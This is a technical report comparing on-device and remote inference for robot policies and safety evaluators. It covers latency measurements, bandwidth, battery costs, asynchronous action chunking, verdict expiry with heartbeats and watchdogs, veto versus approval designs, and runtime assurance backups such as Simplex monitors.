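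Neither system was safe in every test. When the server was moderately busy, the remote system braked too late at 60 mph, but the on-device system failed at both 40 and 60 mph. With the slowest 1% of network delays, the remote system was unsafe for trucks even at 40 mph.

The researchers describe delays of 55 to 65 ms as rare. However, they report injecting delays from the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of their measurements, so the 55 to 65 ms delays appear to be the 90th percentile. If so, one request in ten would be at least that slow, which isn't rare for a system that makes ten requests a second.

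### Tests on real robots

Pohland and colleagues used physical robots. In one task, a pair of small arms had 70 seconds to pass a roll of tape between them and put it in a box. The policy was π0.5, the VLA that Wu and colleagues used to fold garments. It produced action chunks of 50 movements, and the arms carried out 20 movements from each chunk. The team ran the task 20 times with each computer.

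| Computer | Location | Time to compute an action chunk | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Remote, with a network round trip under 15 ms | 60 ms | 80% |
| Jetson Thor | On-device | 144 ms | 80% |
| Jetson AGX Orin | On-device | 440 ms | 30% |

Even with the network included, the remote model answered in about half the time of the Thor, NVIDIA's newer robot computer. The faster answers did not raise the success rate or shorten successful runs, which took about 34 seconds on both. Both computers delivered each new chunk before the old one ran out. The Orin often didn't, so the arms moved in jerks and missed or dropped the tape.

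*What if robots didn't need all their AI onboard?* (Potts, 2026), a Microsoft blog post, says that moving inference off the robot can improve task success. In these tests, the remote model improved success compared with running on the Orin, but not compared with the Thor. A robot maker that can afford the Thor, the better on-board computer, would need another reason to use a remote model.

The team then moved the model to an edge server, a DGX Spark workstation, and added a variable network delay that averaged 10 ms in each direction. Success fell from 80% to 70%, a difference of two runs in twenty. Even if the delay had no effect, a gap at least that large would appear in about seven out of ten such experiments, so the result is weak evidence for the paper's statement that a few tens of milliseconds can reduce accuracy by over 10%. Success returned to 80% when the team replaced the workstation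 with the A100, but that change is equally hard to interpret.

A second task was closer to a safety check. A small wheeled robot turned a corner, met an obstacle that wasn't on its map, and had to detect it and update the map before reaching it. The robot succeeded every time with a good connection and 80% of the time with the added delay. Four extra failures in twenty would occur by chance in about one experiment in ten, so the delay may have caused them, but the result isn't conclusive.

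An on-device computer can be unreliable even without a network. In the same task, the robot avoided the obstacle in only 70% of runs when it used the Jetson Orin Nano, the smallest of the on-device computers. On average, the Nano updated the map about as quickly as the larger computers, but its slowest updates took up to half a second.

In the Qwen Team's *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026), remote and on-device models were almost equally fast on average. The team tested a 4-billion-parameter navigation model on a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. A remote server took 196 ms per answer, including the network, and a Jetson Thor on the robot took 204 ms. The remote times varied more and occasionally spiked, which matters more than the 8 ms difference, and the team considers the on-device version more dependable for urgent tasks such as following a moving person. The Thor needed optimizations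 to reach that speed, including a version of the model with less precise numbers.

All these models output movements or positions. An evaluator that answers in words is slower because it generates one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Pohland and colleagues timed a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters that wrote 32-token answers. It took 1.2 seconds on the A100, and their figures imply about 1.7 seconds on the Thor. The A100 handled four requests at once in 1.4 seconds, so one remote GPU could answer four robots sooner than each robot's own Thor could. Neither computer would have been quick enough for the hospital delivery robot in the previous section, which had 0.58 seconds to react.

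### How the answer changes with the network and the size of the model

Jiang and colleagues calculated latencies for many more combinations than anyone could easily build. For each step in a model, they calculated the time a processor needs to do the arithmetic and the time it needs to fetch the numbers from memory, and took the longer of the two. They then added the network delay. The table gives their results for π0, the predecessor of π0.5. On a Jetson Thor carried by the robot, the calculated latency is 52.6 ms.

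| Connection | Server with a data-centre GPU (B100) | Server with a desktop graphics card (RTX 4090) |
|---|---|---|
| Wired, 1,000 Mbps | 3.8 ms | 31.6 ms |
| Wi-Fi 6 | 10.8 ms | 38.7 ms |
| 5G | 27.8 ms | 55.7 ms |
| 4G | 73.0 ms | 100.9 ms |
| Wired, then a nearby cloud data centre | 23.4 ms | Not calculated |
| 4G, then a distant cloud data centre | 273.4 ms | Not calculated |

By these figures, a remote server with a B100 is faster than the robot's own computer over every network connection except 4G. Over Wi-Fi, even a remote desktop graphics card is faster than the robot's own computer.

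The calculations overestimate the performance of both computers and networks. They assume perfectly efficient software, but in the researchers' measurements of π0 on an RTX 4090, the real system reached 73 to 83% of the calculated speed. Less carefully tuned software does worse. Pohland and colleagues' measured times for π0.5 were nearly three times the calculated π0 figure on the Thor and almost four times on the A100. Since both were slower than calculated, the remote GPU was still faster.

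The optimism about networks matters more. Jiang and colleagues assume that Wi-Fi 6 always adds 3.5 ms in each direction, plus the time to send the data. Pohland and colleagues measured the round trip on a Wi-Fi 6 network while other robots were sending video over it. The average rose to nearly 25 ms, and the standard deviation, which measures how far individual times stray from the average, reached 50 ms. At that average, the B100's total over Wi-Fi 6 would be about 29 ms, well below the Thor's 52.6 ms, but the times vary so much that many answers would arrive later than the Thor's.

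Remote computing has a greater speed advantage with larger models, because the time saved on inference grows while the network delay stays the same. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a model with 16.7 billion parameters could run 2.1 times a second on a Thor and 39.7 times a second on a B100, or about 476 ms per run against 25 ms. The remote model would therefore be faster as long as the network added less than about 450 ms, and a 4G link to a distant data centre adds about 270 ms. A model with 81 billion parameters doesn't fit on the Thor, but a B100 could run it almost ten times a second.

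Jiang and colleagues found that splitting a model between a server and the robot was slower than using the server alone, and in most cases slower than using the robot alone. In the split they considered, the server runs the part that interprets images and language, and the robot runs the smaller part that generates movements. The robot can't start generating movements until it has downloaded the server's intermediate results, which takes 44 ms over Wi-Fi 7 and 258 ms over 5G.

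### Bandwidth

A network that works well for one robot may not have enough capacity for a fleet. The tape-passing arms in Pohland and colleagues' tests had three cameras, each recording 30 frames a second. Sending the video without loss of quality took about 100 Mbps. At the upload speed that Jiang and colleagues assume for Wi-Fi 6, six such robots would exceed the network's capacity.

Ordinary video compression reduced the bandwidth to 12 or 6.5 Mbps, but the arms then failed more often. Lower-quality video also made it harder for a robot to recognise its surroundings. Pohland and colleagues had a wheeled robot map the objects in their laboratory, starting with 640 by 480 pixel pictures at 15 a second, which took 20.3 Mbps. At one picture a second, the bandwidth fell to 1.8 Mbps and the map contained 71% of the objects in the original map. Pictures of 160 by 120 pixels, still at 15 a second,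 needed about the same bandwidth and preserved 81% of the objects.

For a moving robot making a map, many poor pictures were therefore better than a few good ones. Reading the label on a bottle probably requires a good picture instead, because the letters are unreadable if the picture is too small. The label check also needs far less bandwidth, because the robot can send one sharp picture when it picks the bottle up. Bandwidth is mainly a problem for checks that have to run continuously, which also tolerate the least delay from a congested network.

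### The cost of carrying the computer

A safety evaluator on the robot has to share memory with everything else the robot runs. Pohland and colleagues found that their programs for mapping, planning, navigation and handling objects needed about 50 gigabytes together, which is more than the 32 on the Orin they used but less than the 128 on the Thor. That total leaves out DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter model that predicts video of what will happen next and needs over 120 gigabytes by itself. A robot could save memory by loading each model only when it needs it, but loading takes many seconds, so an evaluator for sudden hazards would have to stay in memory.

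Local computing also drains the battery. The Stretch 3, a household robot in the study, has a 216 watt-hour battery, and its motors and sensors draw 30 watts. A small computer that only sends data to a server draws about 6 watts more, so the robot can run for six hours. The researchers estimate that a powerful on-board GPU drains the battery up to 160% faster, which could cut the running time to about two and a quarter hours.

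The saving is smaller for a humanoid because its motors use much more power. According to Chiam and colleagues, a typical humanoid has a battery of about 2 kilowatt-hours and draws a few hundred watts in normal motion. That includes 40 to 130 watts for a Jetson Thor, while a board that sends data to a server instead would need 20 to 30 watts. If the robot draws 400 watts in total, it runs for five hours, and moving the models to a server would add about ten minutes to two hours.

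Putting a data-centre GPU on the robot itself isn't practical. Chiam and colleagues put the power draw of a current one at 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts, and it needs liquid cooling. Their figures imply that a humanoid's battery would last over an hour powering it, rather than the minutes they state, but that is still too short for a working robot.

Offloading moves electricity use to the server and may increase it. In the braking study by Sharma and colleagues, the server's GPU used 1.66 joules to process a frame with the larger detector. The Orin used 0.75 joules with the same detector and 0.58 with the medium one.

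Chiam and colleagues report that Figure runs its Helix model entirely on the robot, while the robotics company Physical Intelligence runs its newer π0.7 on a data-centre GPU. They also suggest that smaller firms such as Sunday, which makes a household robot called Memo, may start with on-device models because their first robots do a narrow range of jobs.

Success rates from working robots can't show whether a local or remote model is better unless someone tries both. Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) reports that Memo folded laundry successfully in 99.1% of 785 attempts, but it doesn't compare a local model with a remote one. A robot with an on-device model may also still need the network. When Memo worked in 20 homes in autumn 2026, people took over by remote control for 0.2% of the working time, according to 周 (2026), in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*. If a home's internet connection fails,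 the robot can't get that help, wherever its model runs.

### A dedicated server and an external API

None of these results shows that an external API call is fast enough for urgent checks, because in each case the people operating the robot decided what else the computer did. Sharma and colleagues used their own server and avoided the public cloud because they couldn't control how its speed varied with the time of day and other customers' work. Pohland and colleagues rented a cloud machine and ran their own copy of the model on it. The Qwen Team also ran its own model on a remote server.

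How programs share a GPU makes a large difference to latency. Pohland and colleagues ran the π0.5 policy and the mapping program on the same A100. When the programs took turns, which is the GPU's default, the policy's latency rose by 75%. When they competed freely, which is another common method, it rose by 230%. When the team reserved 90% of the GPU for the policy, it rose by only 3%. The mapping program then took more than three times as long per picture, but a late map did little harm.

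An API customer can't usually reserve the computer like this. The provider decides how to share its machines among customers, so a robot's safety check may wait behind other customers' requests. Providers also limit how many requests each customer can make. A robot that makes ten checks a second makes 600 a minute, so a limit of 1,000 a minute, for example, wouldn't cover two robots. Providers ordinarily set no deadline for individual answers. They may promise that the service will be available for a certain share of the month, but a service that takes eight seconds to answer still counts as available.

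The main reason to use these services is that their models tend to be much larger than the ones compared above. The 3-billion-parameter model that took 1.2 seconds to write a short answer ran on an otherwise idle GPU, with no network in between. Providers have faster hardware and better software, but a robot's request also has to cross the internet and wait in a queue. An API is reasonable for checking which medicine bottle is which before the robot picks one up, but poorly suited to deciding whether to brake.

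A dedicated server can meet a longer deadline quite reliably. Chiam and colleagues ran DreamZero on a B300, a current data-centre GPU, and had it serve several robots in turn. Each answer gave a robot 1.6 seconds of movement, so the next one had to arrive within that time. With seven robots, the 99th percentile latency was 1.16 seconds and no answer missed its deadline. The test assumed a fixed network round trip of 10 ms, as if the server were in the same building. It also used a shortened version of the model's calculation without testing how well robots would perform with it. The result is therefore more useful as evidence about timing than about which model to use.

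Servers and APIs also sometimes fail completely. A service that is available 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. On-board computers usually fail one at a time, but when a shared service goes down, every robot that depends on it loses its evaluator at once. All of a hospital's delivery robots could then stop in the corridors.

### One late answer in a hundred

An evaluator that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If 99% of a remote model's answers arrive on time, 360 of those checks are late, or one every ten seconds on average. A robot that stopped for each late check would get very little done.

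The robot could instead ignore a single late answer and stop only after three in a row. If late answers occurred independently, three in a row would happen about once every 28 hours of operation. The robot would continue for a few tenths of a second longer without a valid check, and its reaction-time budget has to cover that extra time.

Late answers tend to cluster, however. A robot that drives behind a metal lift shaft, or shares its Wi-Fi with a video call, gets many in a row. The same 360 late checks could be a single gap of 36 seconds, in which a delivery robot moving at 1.5 m/s would travel 54 m unsupervised. Two connections with the same 99th percentile latency can therefore need very different precautions, so a developer choosing between them should ask how long the longest gaps are as well as what percentage of answers are late.

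Late answers matter much less for occasional checks. A care robot that asks a remote model about each object before picking it up might make 60 checks an hour. If 1% are late, the robot waits a few extra seconds about once every 100 minutes.

In either case, the robot must be able to recognize when an answer is overdue. Chiam and colleagues recommend timers that detect when the server has stopped responding, limits on how old a remote command can be, and simple local control that takes over when the connection fails. The timers have to run on the robot because a warning sent from elsewhere can't reach it once the connection is lost.

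## Can a robot keep moving while it waits for a remote answer?

A robot can move smoothly through a delay of several hundred milliseconds if its policy has already planned that far ahead. While it waits, it is acting on an old camera image, and the model can't respond to anything that has happened since. This is a much more serious problem when the robot is working next to people than when it is folding laundry alone.

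### Acting on one chunk while computing the next

Most recent VLAs produce actions in sequences called chunks. In Physical Intelligence's *Real-Time Action Chunking with Large Models* (2025), each chunk has 50 actions, enough for one second of movement. The simplest way to use chunks is to carry out some of the actions, stop, send a new image to the model and wait for the next chunk. Physical Intelligence ran its earlier models this way, including π0.5. The arm starts every chunk from rest, so consecutive chunks can't clash, but the pauses slow the robot down and put it in situations that its training data doesn't contain.

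Asynchronous inference removes the pauses by requesting the next chunk before the current one runs out. *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026) gives the rule for when to send the request. If the robot uses $s$ actions per chunk and the delay lasts $d$ actions, it sends the request after $s - d$ actions. The delay includes both the model's computation and the network, as in *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026). For example, if an arm carries out 50 actions a second and a new chunk takes 150 ms to arrive, the delay lasts about 8 actions. An arm that uses 20 actions from each chunk would therefore request the next one after about 12.

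| Time | Camera and model | Arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Image 1 goes to the model | Continues with an earlier chunk |
| 150 ms | Chunk 1 arrives | Starts chunk 1 |
| 400 ms | Image 2 goes to the model | Has carried out 12 actions from chunk 1 |
| 550 ms | Chunk 2 arrives | Finishes its 20th action and starts chunk 2 |

By the end of the 20th action, the image it is based on is 0.55 seconds old. If someone's hand comes into view just after image 1, it first appears in image 2, and the arm can't respond until 550 ms. A hand moving at 1.6 m/s, the walking speed in the separation formulas, covers almost 0.9 m in that time. The camera's lag would add a little more.

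The stop-and-wait method is even slower to respond. The robot would take image 2 only after the 20th action, at 550 ms, and then stand still until 700 ms. Asynchronous inference therefore lets the robot respond sooner as well as move more smoothly, but the robot still can't respond faster than the model. *EagleVLA* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the robot responds to an event $\Delta$ to $\Delta + L$ actions later, where $\Delta$ is the delay measured in actions and $L$ is the number of actions the robot uses from each chunk. Requesting a new chunk as soon as the last one arrives makes $L$ equal to $\Delta$. In the example, that would cut the slowest response to about 300 ms, during which the hand would still move half a metre.

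### Joining the chunks without a jerk

Consecutive chunks can conflict even if both are good plans. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives the example of an arm that has started to go over an obstacle when a new chunk arrives that goes under it. Switching to the new chunk would jerk the arm downwards. Averaging the two plans would make the change gentler but could send the arm into the obstacle.

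Real-time chunking lets the robot keep carrying out its current chunk of actions while it waits for the next one. When the robot requests a new chunk, it estimates the delay as the longest it has seen recently, for example the time taken by eight actions. The robot will have carried out those eight actions before the new chunk arrives, so the algorithm freezes them at their values in the old chunk. The model then generates the remaining actions to follow on from the frozen ones, much as an image generator fills in a missing part of a picture.

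The model produces a chunk by starting with random numbers and refining them in several steps. At each step, the algorithm pulls the new actions towards the old ones. The strength of the pull on action $i$, counting from zero, is

$$W_i = \begin{cases} 1 & i < d \\ c_i\,\dfrac{e^{c_i}-1}{e-1} & d \le i < H-s \\ 0 & i \ge H-s \end{cases} \qquad c_i = \frac{H-s-i}{H-s-d+1}$$

where $H$ is the number of actions in a chunk. With 50 actions per chunk, 20 used and a delay of eight, the first eight actions get a weight of 1. The weight then falls from 0.89 at the ninth action to about 0.17 at the 20th and nearly zero at the 30th. The last 20 actions lie beyond the end of the old chunk, so the model chooses them freely.

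The method limits the delay to half the length of a chunk, or half a second for a one-second chunk. When a chunk arrives, its first $d$ actions are already in the past, and the robot needs at least $d$ more to keep moving until the next chunk arrives. If a remote model takes longer than the limit, the robot runs out of actions and has to pause.

Black and colleagues tested real-time chunking on six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match, plugging in an Ethernet cable and making a bed. The model ran on a remote computer over a local network. The team tested two added delays, the longer of which was 200 ms and brought the total to over 300 ms. Neither reduced the rate at which the robot completed tasks with real-time chunking, but with stop-and-wait the rate fell steadily as the delay grew. When the team averaged overlapping chunks instead, both added delays made the arms oscillate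 so much that they triggered the protective stop.

These experiments measured task progress and speed. In all six tasks, the objects mostly stay put until the robot moves them, so an old image remains a good guide to the scene. Real-time chunking prevents the pauses and jerks that a slow model causes, but it doesn't help the robot detect new events any sooner. If a hand enters the scene, the robot may even respond a little less sharply once a new image shows it, because the algorithm pulls the new chunk towards a plan the model made before the hand appeared.

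### Standing still and moving blind

A delay affects a robot that stops to wait very differently from one that keeps moving. In *vla.cpp*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested the first case by delaying each chunk by up to two seconds on a real ALOHA robot, which stood still while it waited. The robot succeeded in at least nine of ten attempts at every delay. In a separate test, a UR10e arm picked up a cup and put it in a basket, using four computers with very different speeds. It succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts with a round trip of 0.11 seconds, and in 14 of 20 with a round trip of 3.7 seconds, when it spent 73% of its time waiting.

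The same team then varied how long a simulated robot acted between images. The robot's policy produced chunks of 50 actions, and the team ran 50 attempts at each setting.

| Actions carried out before the next image | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82% |
| 4 | 94% |
| 16 | 98% |
| 32 | 80% |
| 50 | 38% |

Carrying out the whole chunk without a new image cut success to 38%, even though nobody disturbed the scene. The robot's own small errors probably made the end of the plan wrong. Waiting motionless for two seconds did no measurable harm, so the danger comes from how far the robot moves without a new image. However, Nguyen and colleagues measured only task success, in scenes where almost nothing else moved. A robot can't hit anyone while it stands still, but it may start again with a plan for a scene that has since changed.

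EagleVLA tries to make up for the delay with a small network that predicts what the large model's internal description of the image will be when the next chunk of actions is ready. The network bases this prediction on the description of the last image and on the actions the robot has already committed to. In simulation, with a delay of nine actions, this method succeeded in about 96% of attempts on average across four groups of tasks, compared with 89% for real-time chunking.

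The forecast works because the robot causes most of the changes in these tasks. If its gripper is closing on a bowl, the bowl will soon be in the gripper. But the network can't forecast that someone will walk in. The network also estimates its own confidence, and while confidence is high, the robot skips both the large model and the new camera image. This reduces the reported reaction time on a Jetson Orin to 97 ms, compared with 271 ms for a full run of the model. Since the confidence estimate comes from the old image and the planned actions, a hand that appears after that image was taken can't lower it. The 97 ms therefore describes how often the robot revises its movements, and the robot could take much longer to respond to an unexpected hand. Yang, Wang and colleagues measured task success and speed but did not test safety.

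### A slow model for goals and a fast one for movement

Another approach is to give the robot a fast model that reads sensor data directly, as in the layered design of Figure's Helix 02. The slow network turns an instruction such as "Carry the bowls to the counter" into a goal, which it passes to the fast network as a set of numbers. The fast network runs 200 times a second, each time combining that goal with the latest data from the head and palm cameras, the fingertips and the joints. If a bowl slips, the fast network can tighten the grip without waiting for the slow one, which ran only 7 to 9 times a second in the original Helix.

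The company has since released a newer model. It tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes that were new to it, according to IT之家's *人形机器人可“自主做家务”，Figure发布Helix 2.5模型* (2026), which gives no rates for this version.

Helix runs on the robot, but the same design can be split between a robot and a remote computer. Chiam and colleagues argue that the slow layer is the natural one to move to a data centre, because the fast layer can keep following the latest plan while it waits for the next one. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called CloudEdgeVLA, in which a 7-billion-parameter remote model processes an old image and a small local network combines the result with a current one. During training, the researchers paired old and current images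 with the same correct action. This steered the remote model towards representing the task, which changes slowly, and left details that change quickly to the local network.

In simulation, with random delays of up to 40 control steps, CloudEdgeVLA succeeded in 73.5% of attempts on average, compared with under 2% for the best of the other methods. With delays of up to ten steps, removing the current image reduced success on one group of tasks from 94% to 81%. The researchers also had a real arm put a toy bear in a box, and sometimes moved the target by up to 10 cm while the arm was reaching. With one second of added network delay, the arm succeeded in eight of ten attempts when the target stayed still and seven of ten when it moved.

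The moving-target test shows that a robot can respond to a new event without waiting for the remote model. But the researchers measured only whether the bear ended up in the box. A local network that has learned to follow a moving target hasn't necessarily learned to avoid a hand, and it may be unable to tell that a bottle contains bleach. If only the remote model can recognise a hazard, the robot will keep pursuing its old goal until that model's answer arrives.

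### Steering around what the remote model hasn't seen

Moving robots have an extra problem with old images. If a remote model tells a robot to head for a point 2 m in front of it, and the robot has since moved forward half a metre, the point is now only 1.5 m away. Yang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *AsyncShield*, correct for this by recording the robot's position over time. Each remote answer carries the timestamp of the image behind it, so the robot can look up where it was at that moment and convert the old points into its present frame of reference:

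$$p_{\text{now}} = T(t)^{-1}\,T(t_a)\,p_{\text{then}}$$

Here $T(t_a)$ is the robot's position and heading when it took the image, and $T(t)$ is its current position and heading. A small local policy then follows the corrected points, but departs from them if the robot's laser scanner detects an obstacle in the way.

Only this experiment measured safety directly. Besides success, the team recorded the share of time the robot spent dangerously close to an obstacle. They simulated a robot crossing a 10 m by 10 m area with seven fixed obstacles and four moving ones. On the good network, every answer took about 200 ms. On the bad one, a tenth of answers took between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds, 15% of messages were lost, and the connection sometimes failed for a second or two.

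| Method | Success, good network | Time too close, good network | Success, bad network | Time too close, bad network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow old points uncorrected | 20% | 5.2% | 17% | 5.5% |
| Real-time chunking, adapted to navigation | 40% | 3.0% | 30% | 4.0% |
| AsyncShield without its obstacle penalty | 40% | 4.2% | 23% | 4.7% |
| AsyncShield with a standard local planner | 67% | 1.3% | 53% | 1.4% |
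| AsyncShield | 80% | 1.2% | 77% | 1.3% |

On the good network, real-time chunking followed the remote model's path more closely than the other main methods, including AsyncShield. It still failed more often than AsyncShield because the path sometimes led into a moving obstacle. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the adapted version of real-time chunking couldn't detect obstacles locally, but a remote plan without a local check has the same weakness. Correcting the old points didn't remove this weakness either, as AsyncShield spent over three times as long too close to obstacles without its obstacle penalty.

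Task success is a poor measure of safety. The version with a standard planner, for example, stayed almost as far from obstacles as the full system did, but it completed far fewer journeys because it often abandoned the remote model's route.

The team also tested AsyncShield on a real four-legged robot with three remote models. With each model, the robot succeeded in 16 to 18 of 20 attempts, compared with 5 to 8 when it followed the remote model directly. Some attempts had 0.5 to 1.5 seconds of added delay. The team reported only success rates for the real robot.

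### When a verdict expires

Like a remote policy, a remote evaluator works from an image that is old by the time its answer arrives, so the robot needs to know which image and which planned actions each verdict refers to. The easiest way is for the robot to attach a timestamp and an ID to each request and for the evaluator to return both with its verdict. The robot can then calculate the verdict's age from its own clock, without synchronising it with the server's. It can also use the timestamps to put verdicts in order, since an old "clear" that arrives late could otherwise cancel a newer "stop".

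Each verdict also needs an expiry time, which should depend on how fast the facts can change. Suppose a delivery robot is moving down a corridor at 0.5 m/s, the nearest person in the image is 4 m away, and the robot needs to start braking while they are at least 1 m apart. If the person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s, the gap closes at 2.1 m/s. A verdict that the way is clear therefore expires 3 / 2.1 = 1.43 seconds after the camera took the image. If the verdict arrives 0.6 seconds after the image was taken, the robot can use it for about 0.8 seconds.

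If the robot sends an image every 0.4 seconds, the next two answers should arrive at 1.0 and 1.4 seconds. It can lose either one without stopping, but if it loses both, it must start braking at 1.43 seconds. This calculation covers only people the camera can see, so a robot passing an open doorway needs a shorter expiry time or a slower speed.

Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ActECC*, set an expiry time for action chunks in a different way. They estimate how many more actions the robot can safely take from a chunk before its path drifts too far from what a fresh plan would give:

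$$\hat h = \max\left\{h : B + \sum_{j=0}^{h-1}\left(\|v_j\|\,\Delta + \lambda\|a_j\|\,\Delta^2\right) \le \delta\right\}$$

$B$ is the movement the robot has already made since the image, $v_j$ and $a_j$ are its planned speed and acceleration at each future step, $\Delta$ is the length of a step, and $\lambda$ weights the acceleration. When the total reaches the limit $\delta$, the chunk expires. The robot requests a new chunk as late as the expected response time allows. If the new chunk is late, the robot waits or starts a recovery behaviour.

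In simulation with π0.5 and a Jetson Thor, this reduced the number of remote requests by 45%, and the arm's average distance from a human demonstrator's path fell from 66 to 61 mm. The team reported neither task success nor safety for these tests. The rule would work poorly for safety verdicts. It delays each request as long as possible, so the robot's surroundings would be checked less often. It also depends only on the robot's own movement, so a slow robot would keep an old verdict for a long time even if people nearby were moving quickly.

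The robot must also detect when answers stop. A heartbeat is a short message that the evaluator sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running and connected. A watchdog is a timer on the robot that starts the safe fallback if no new heartbeat resets it in time. If heartbeats come every 100 ms and the watchdog is set to 300 ms, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s can travel up to 45 cm after the connection fails before it starts braking. The 300 ms delay has to fit within the robot's reaction-time budget, and the distance grows if the designers lengthen the timer to avoid false alarms.

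Heartbeats can't replace expiry times, because a server may send a heartbeat every 100 ms while its model is stuck or the robot's images sit in a five-second queue. A better heartbeat would include the timestamp of the last image the evaluator finished judging. Peng and colleagues say a real deployment of CloudEdgeVLA would still need timestamps and a local fallback for long disconnections, since their robot uses the newest answer it has, however old.

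### Acting until vetoed or waiting for approval

A robot can act unless an evaluator rejects the action, or it can wait until the evaluator approves. We can compare these options by adding a remote evaluator to the earlier arm. The arm's chunks arrive 150 ms after each image, and the evaluator takes another 300 ms to judge each chunk.

With a veto, the arm starts the chunk immediately. If the evaluator sends a veto, it arrives after the arm has carried out 15 of the chunk's 20 actions. That is soon enough to avoid a danger in a later chunk, but probably too late for one in this chunk.

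With approval, the arm doesn't start a chunk until the evaluator has accepted it, which raises the total delay to 450 ms, or 23 actions. If the robot starts computing each chunk only after the previous one is approved, it must use at least 23 actions per chunk to avoid pausing. By the last action, the image used to plan it would be about 0.9 seconds old, and a hand could have moved almost 1.5 m. Approval makes the robot less likely to carry out a bad plan but slower to respond to a new event. If the evaluator took more than 350 ms, the total delay would exceed half the chunk, and the arm would have to pause between chunks.

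An evaluator that needs only the image, such as one that checks for a child in the room, can avoid some of this delay by running at the same time as the policy. Its answer would arrive 300 ms after the image, which is only 150 ms after the chunk.

The two arrangements differ most when something breaks:

| What happens | Robot acts until vetoed | Robot waits for approval |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator is slow | Continues without a verdict | Pauses |
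| The network fails and there is no watchdog | Continues unsupervised | Stops when its last approval runs out |
| The network fails and there is a watchdog | Continues until the timer runs out, then starts its fallback | Stops when its last approval runs out |
| The model gets stuck but heartbeats continue | Continues unsupervised | Stops when its last approval runs out |

If a robot keeps moving unless a remote evaluator sends a veto, silence can mean either that the evaluator found nothing wrong or that it never received the image. A heartbeat listing the images the evaluator has judged would distinguish these cases, but if the robot stops whenever an image is missing from the list, it in effect needs approval to keep moving.

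Approval is the safer choice when the robot can stop safely and the delay is acceptable. A humanoid in mid-stride or a car on a motorway can't safely stop the instant an approval expires, so both need a fallback they can carry out on their own, as the next section describes. With approval, every network fault also delays the robot, and operators whose robots keep stopping may be tempted to lengthen the expiry times until they no longer protect anyone.

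A robot can use both methods in one task. The care robot could carry the bottle across the room unless it receives a veto, using an on-device check to avoid hitting anyone, and then wait for approval before it pours. The remote model has 12 seconds to read the label while the robot walks, so waiting for approval usually adds no delay. If the network fails on the way, the robot still walks to the cup, then holds the bottle upright until it gets an answer or someone takes the bottle away.

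## What can a simple safety controller on the machine guarantee?

A small program on a robot can guarantee that the robot stays within measurable limits, such as a minimum distance from a wall, whatever commands its policy gives. This guarantee depends on accurate sensors, delays that never exceed a known maximum, and a safe way to stop, which some robots lack.

### A backup that can always take over

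In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how his instructor, watching from another aircraft, told him three times by radio to recover. The warnings were correct and early enough, but only the unconscious pilot could have acted on them. During the third call, a computer on the F-16 calculated that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, levelled the wings and pulled up.

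This is runtime assurance, in which a monitor checks a controller that nobody has proved safe and switches to a trusted backup when necessary. The untrusted controller was a person in this case, but in a robot it is usually a learned policy. When the backup is a separate controller that takes over completely, engineers call the design a Simplex architecture.

The backup doesn't need to be able to do the policy's job, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this as fundamental to Simplex. For example, a delivery robot's policy may steer through a crowded ward while its backup only brakes in a straight line. Developers can also retrain the policy without repeating the safety proof, because the proof doesn't depend on how the policy works.

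The monitor has to switch before anything goes wrong. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car that is two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 mph. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no backup can save it. The policy may therefore stay in control only if, whatever it does before the backup can act, the backup will still be able to keep the machine safe:

$$\phi_b(t;x') \in C \quad \text{for all } t \ge 0 \text{ and every } x' \in R_T(x)$$

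Here $C$ is the set of acceptable states, such as those in which the machine isn't touching the wall. $R_T(x)$ is the set of states the machine could reach from its current state $x$ within $T$ seconds. If $x'$ is one of those states, $\phi_b(t;x')$ is the state the machine would be in after the backup had controlled it from $x'$ for $t$ seconds. $T$ is the worst-case delay, including the age of the sensor reading, the wait for the monitor's next check, the calculation time and the time the backup's command takes to reach the motors.

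Because the policy isn't trusted, the monitor has to allow for the worst action the policy could take during the delay $T$. Suppose a delivery robot is moving at 1.5 m/s and can brake or accelerate at 1 m/s². With no delay, it needs 1.1 m to stop. If $T$ is 0.1 seconds and the policy accelerates throughout, the robot needs 1.4 m. If $T$ is a full second, the robot could reach 2.5 m/s before the backup takes over, and it needs 5.1 m. A separate limiter that holds the speed to 1.5 m/s would cut that to 2.6 m.

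Engineers can calculate the safe region in advance or have the monitor simulate the backup's manoeuvre in every cycle. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common shortcut for the first method: shrinking the region by the maximum rate at which the machine's state can change, multiplied by the cycle length. Simulation suits complicated machines better, but it becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs.

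The region that engineers can prove safe is usually smaller than the real one, so the monitor sometimes interrupts a policy that was acting safely. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues reduce this problem for mobile robots by giving the monitor several backups to choose from (*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, 2026). Their system stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults, and it also protected a policy trained by imitation.

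### A speed limit that tightens near a wall

A Simplex monitor lets the robot drive at full speed until the last safe moment and then brakes hard, while a control barrier function slows it gradually.

Suppose the delivery robot must stay at least 0.5 m from a wall. If $d$ is its distance from the wall, its margin is $h = d - 0.5$, and the safe set is every position where $h \ge 0$. The robot stays in the safe set if it starts there and every command satisfies

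$$\dot h \ge -\gamma h$$

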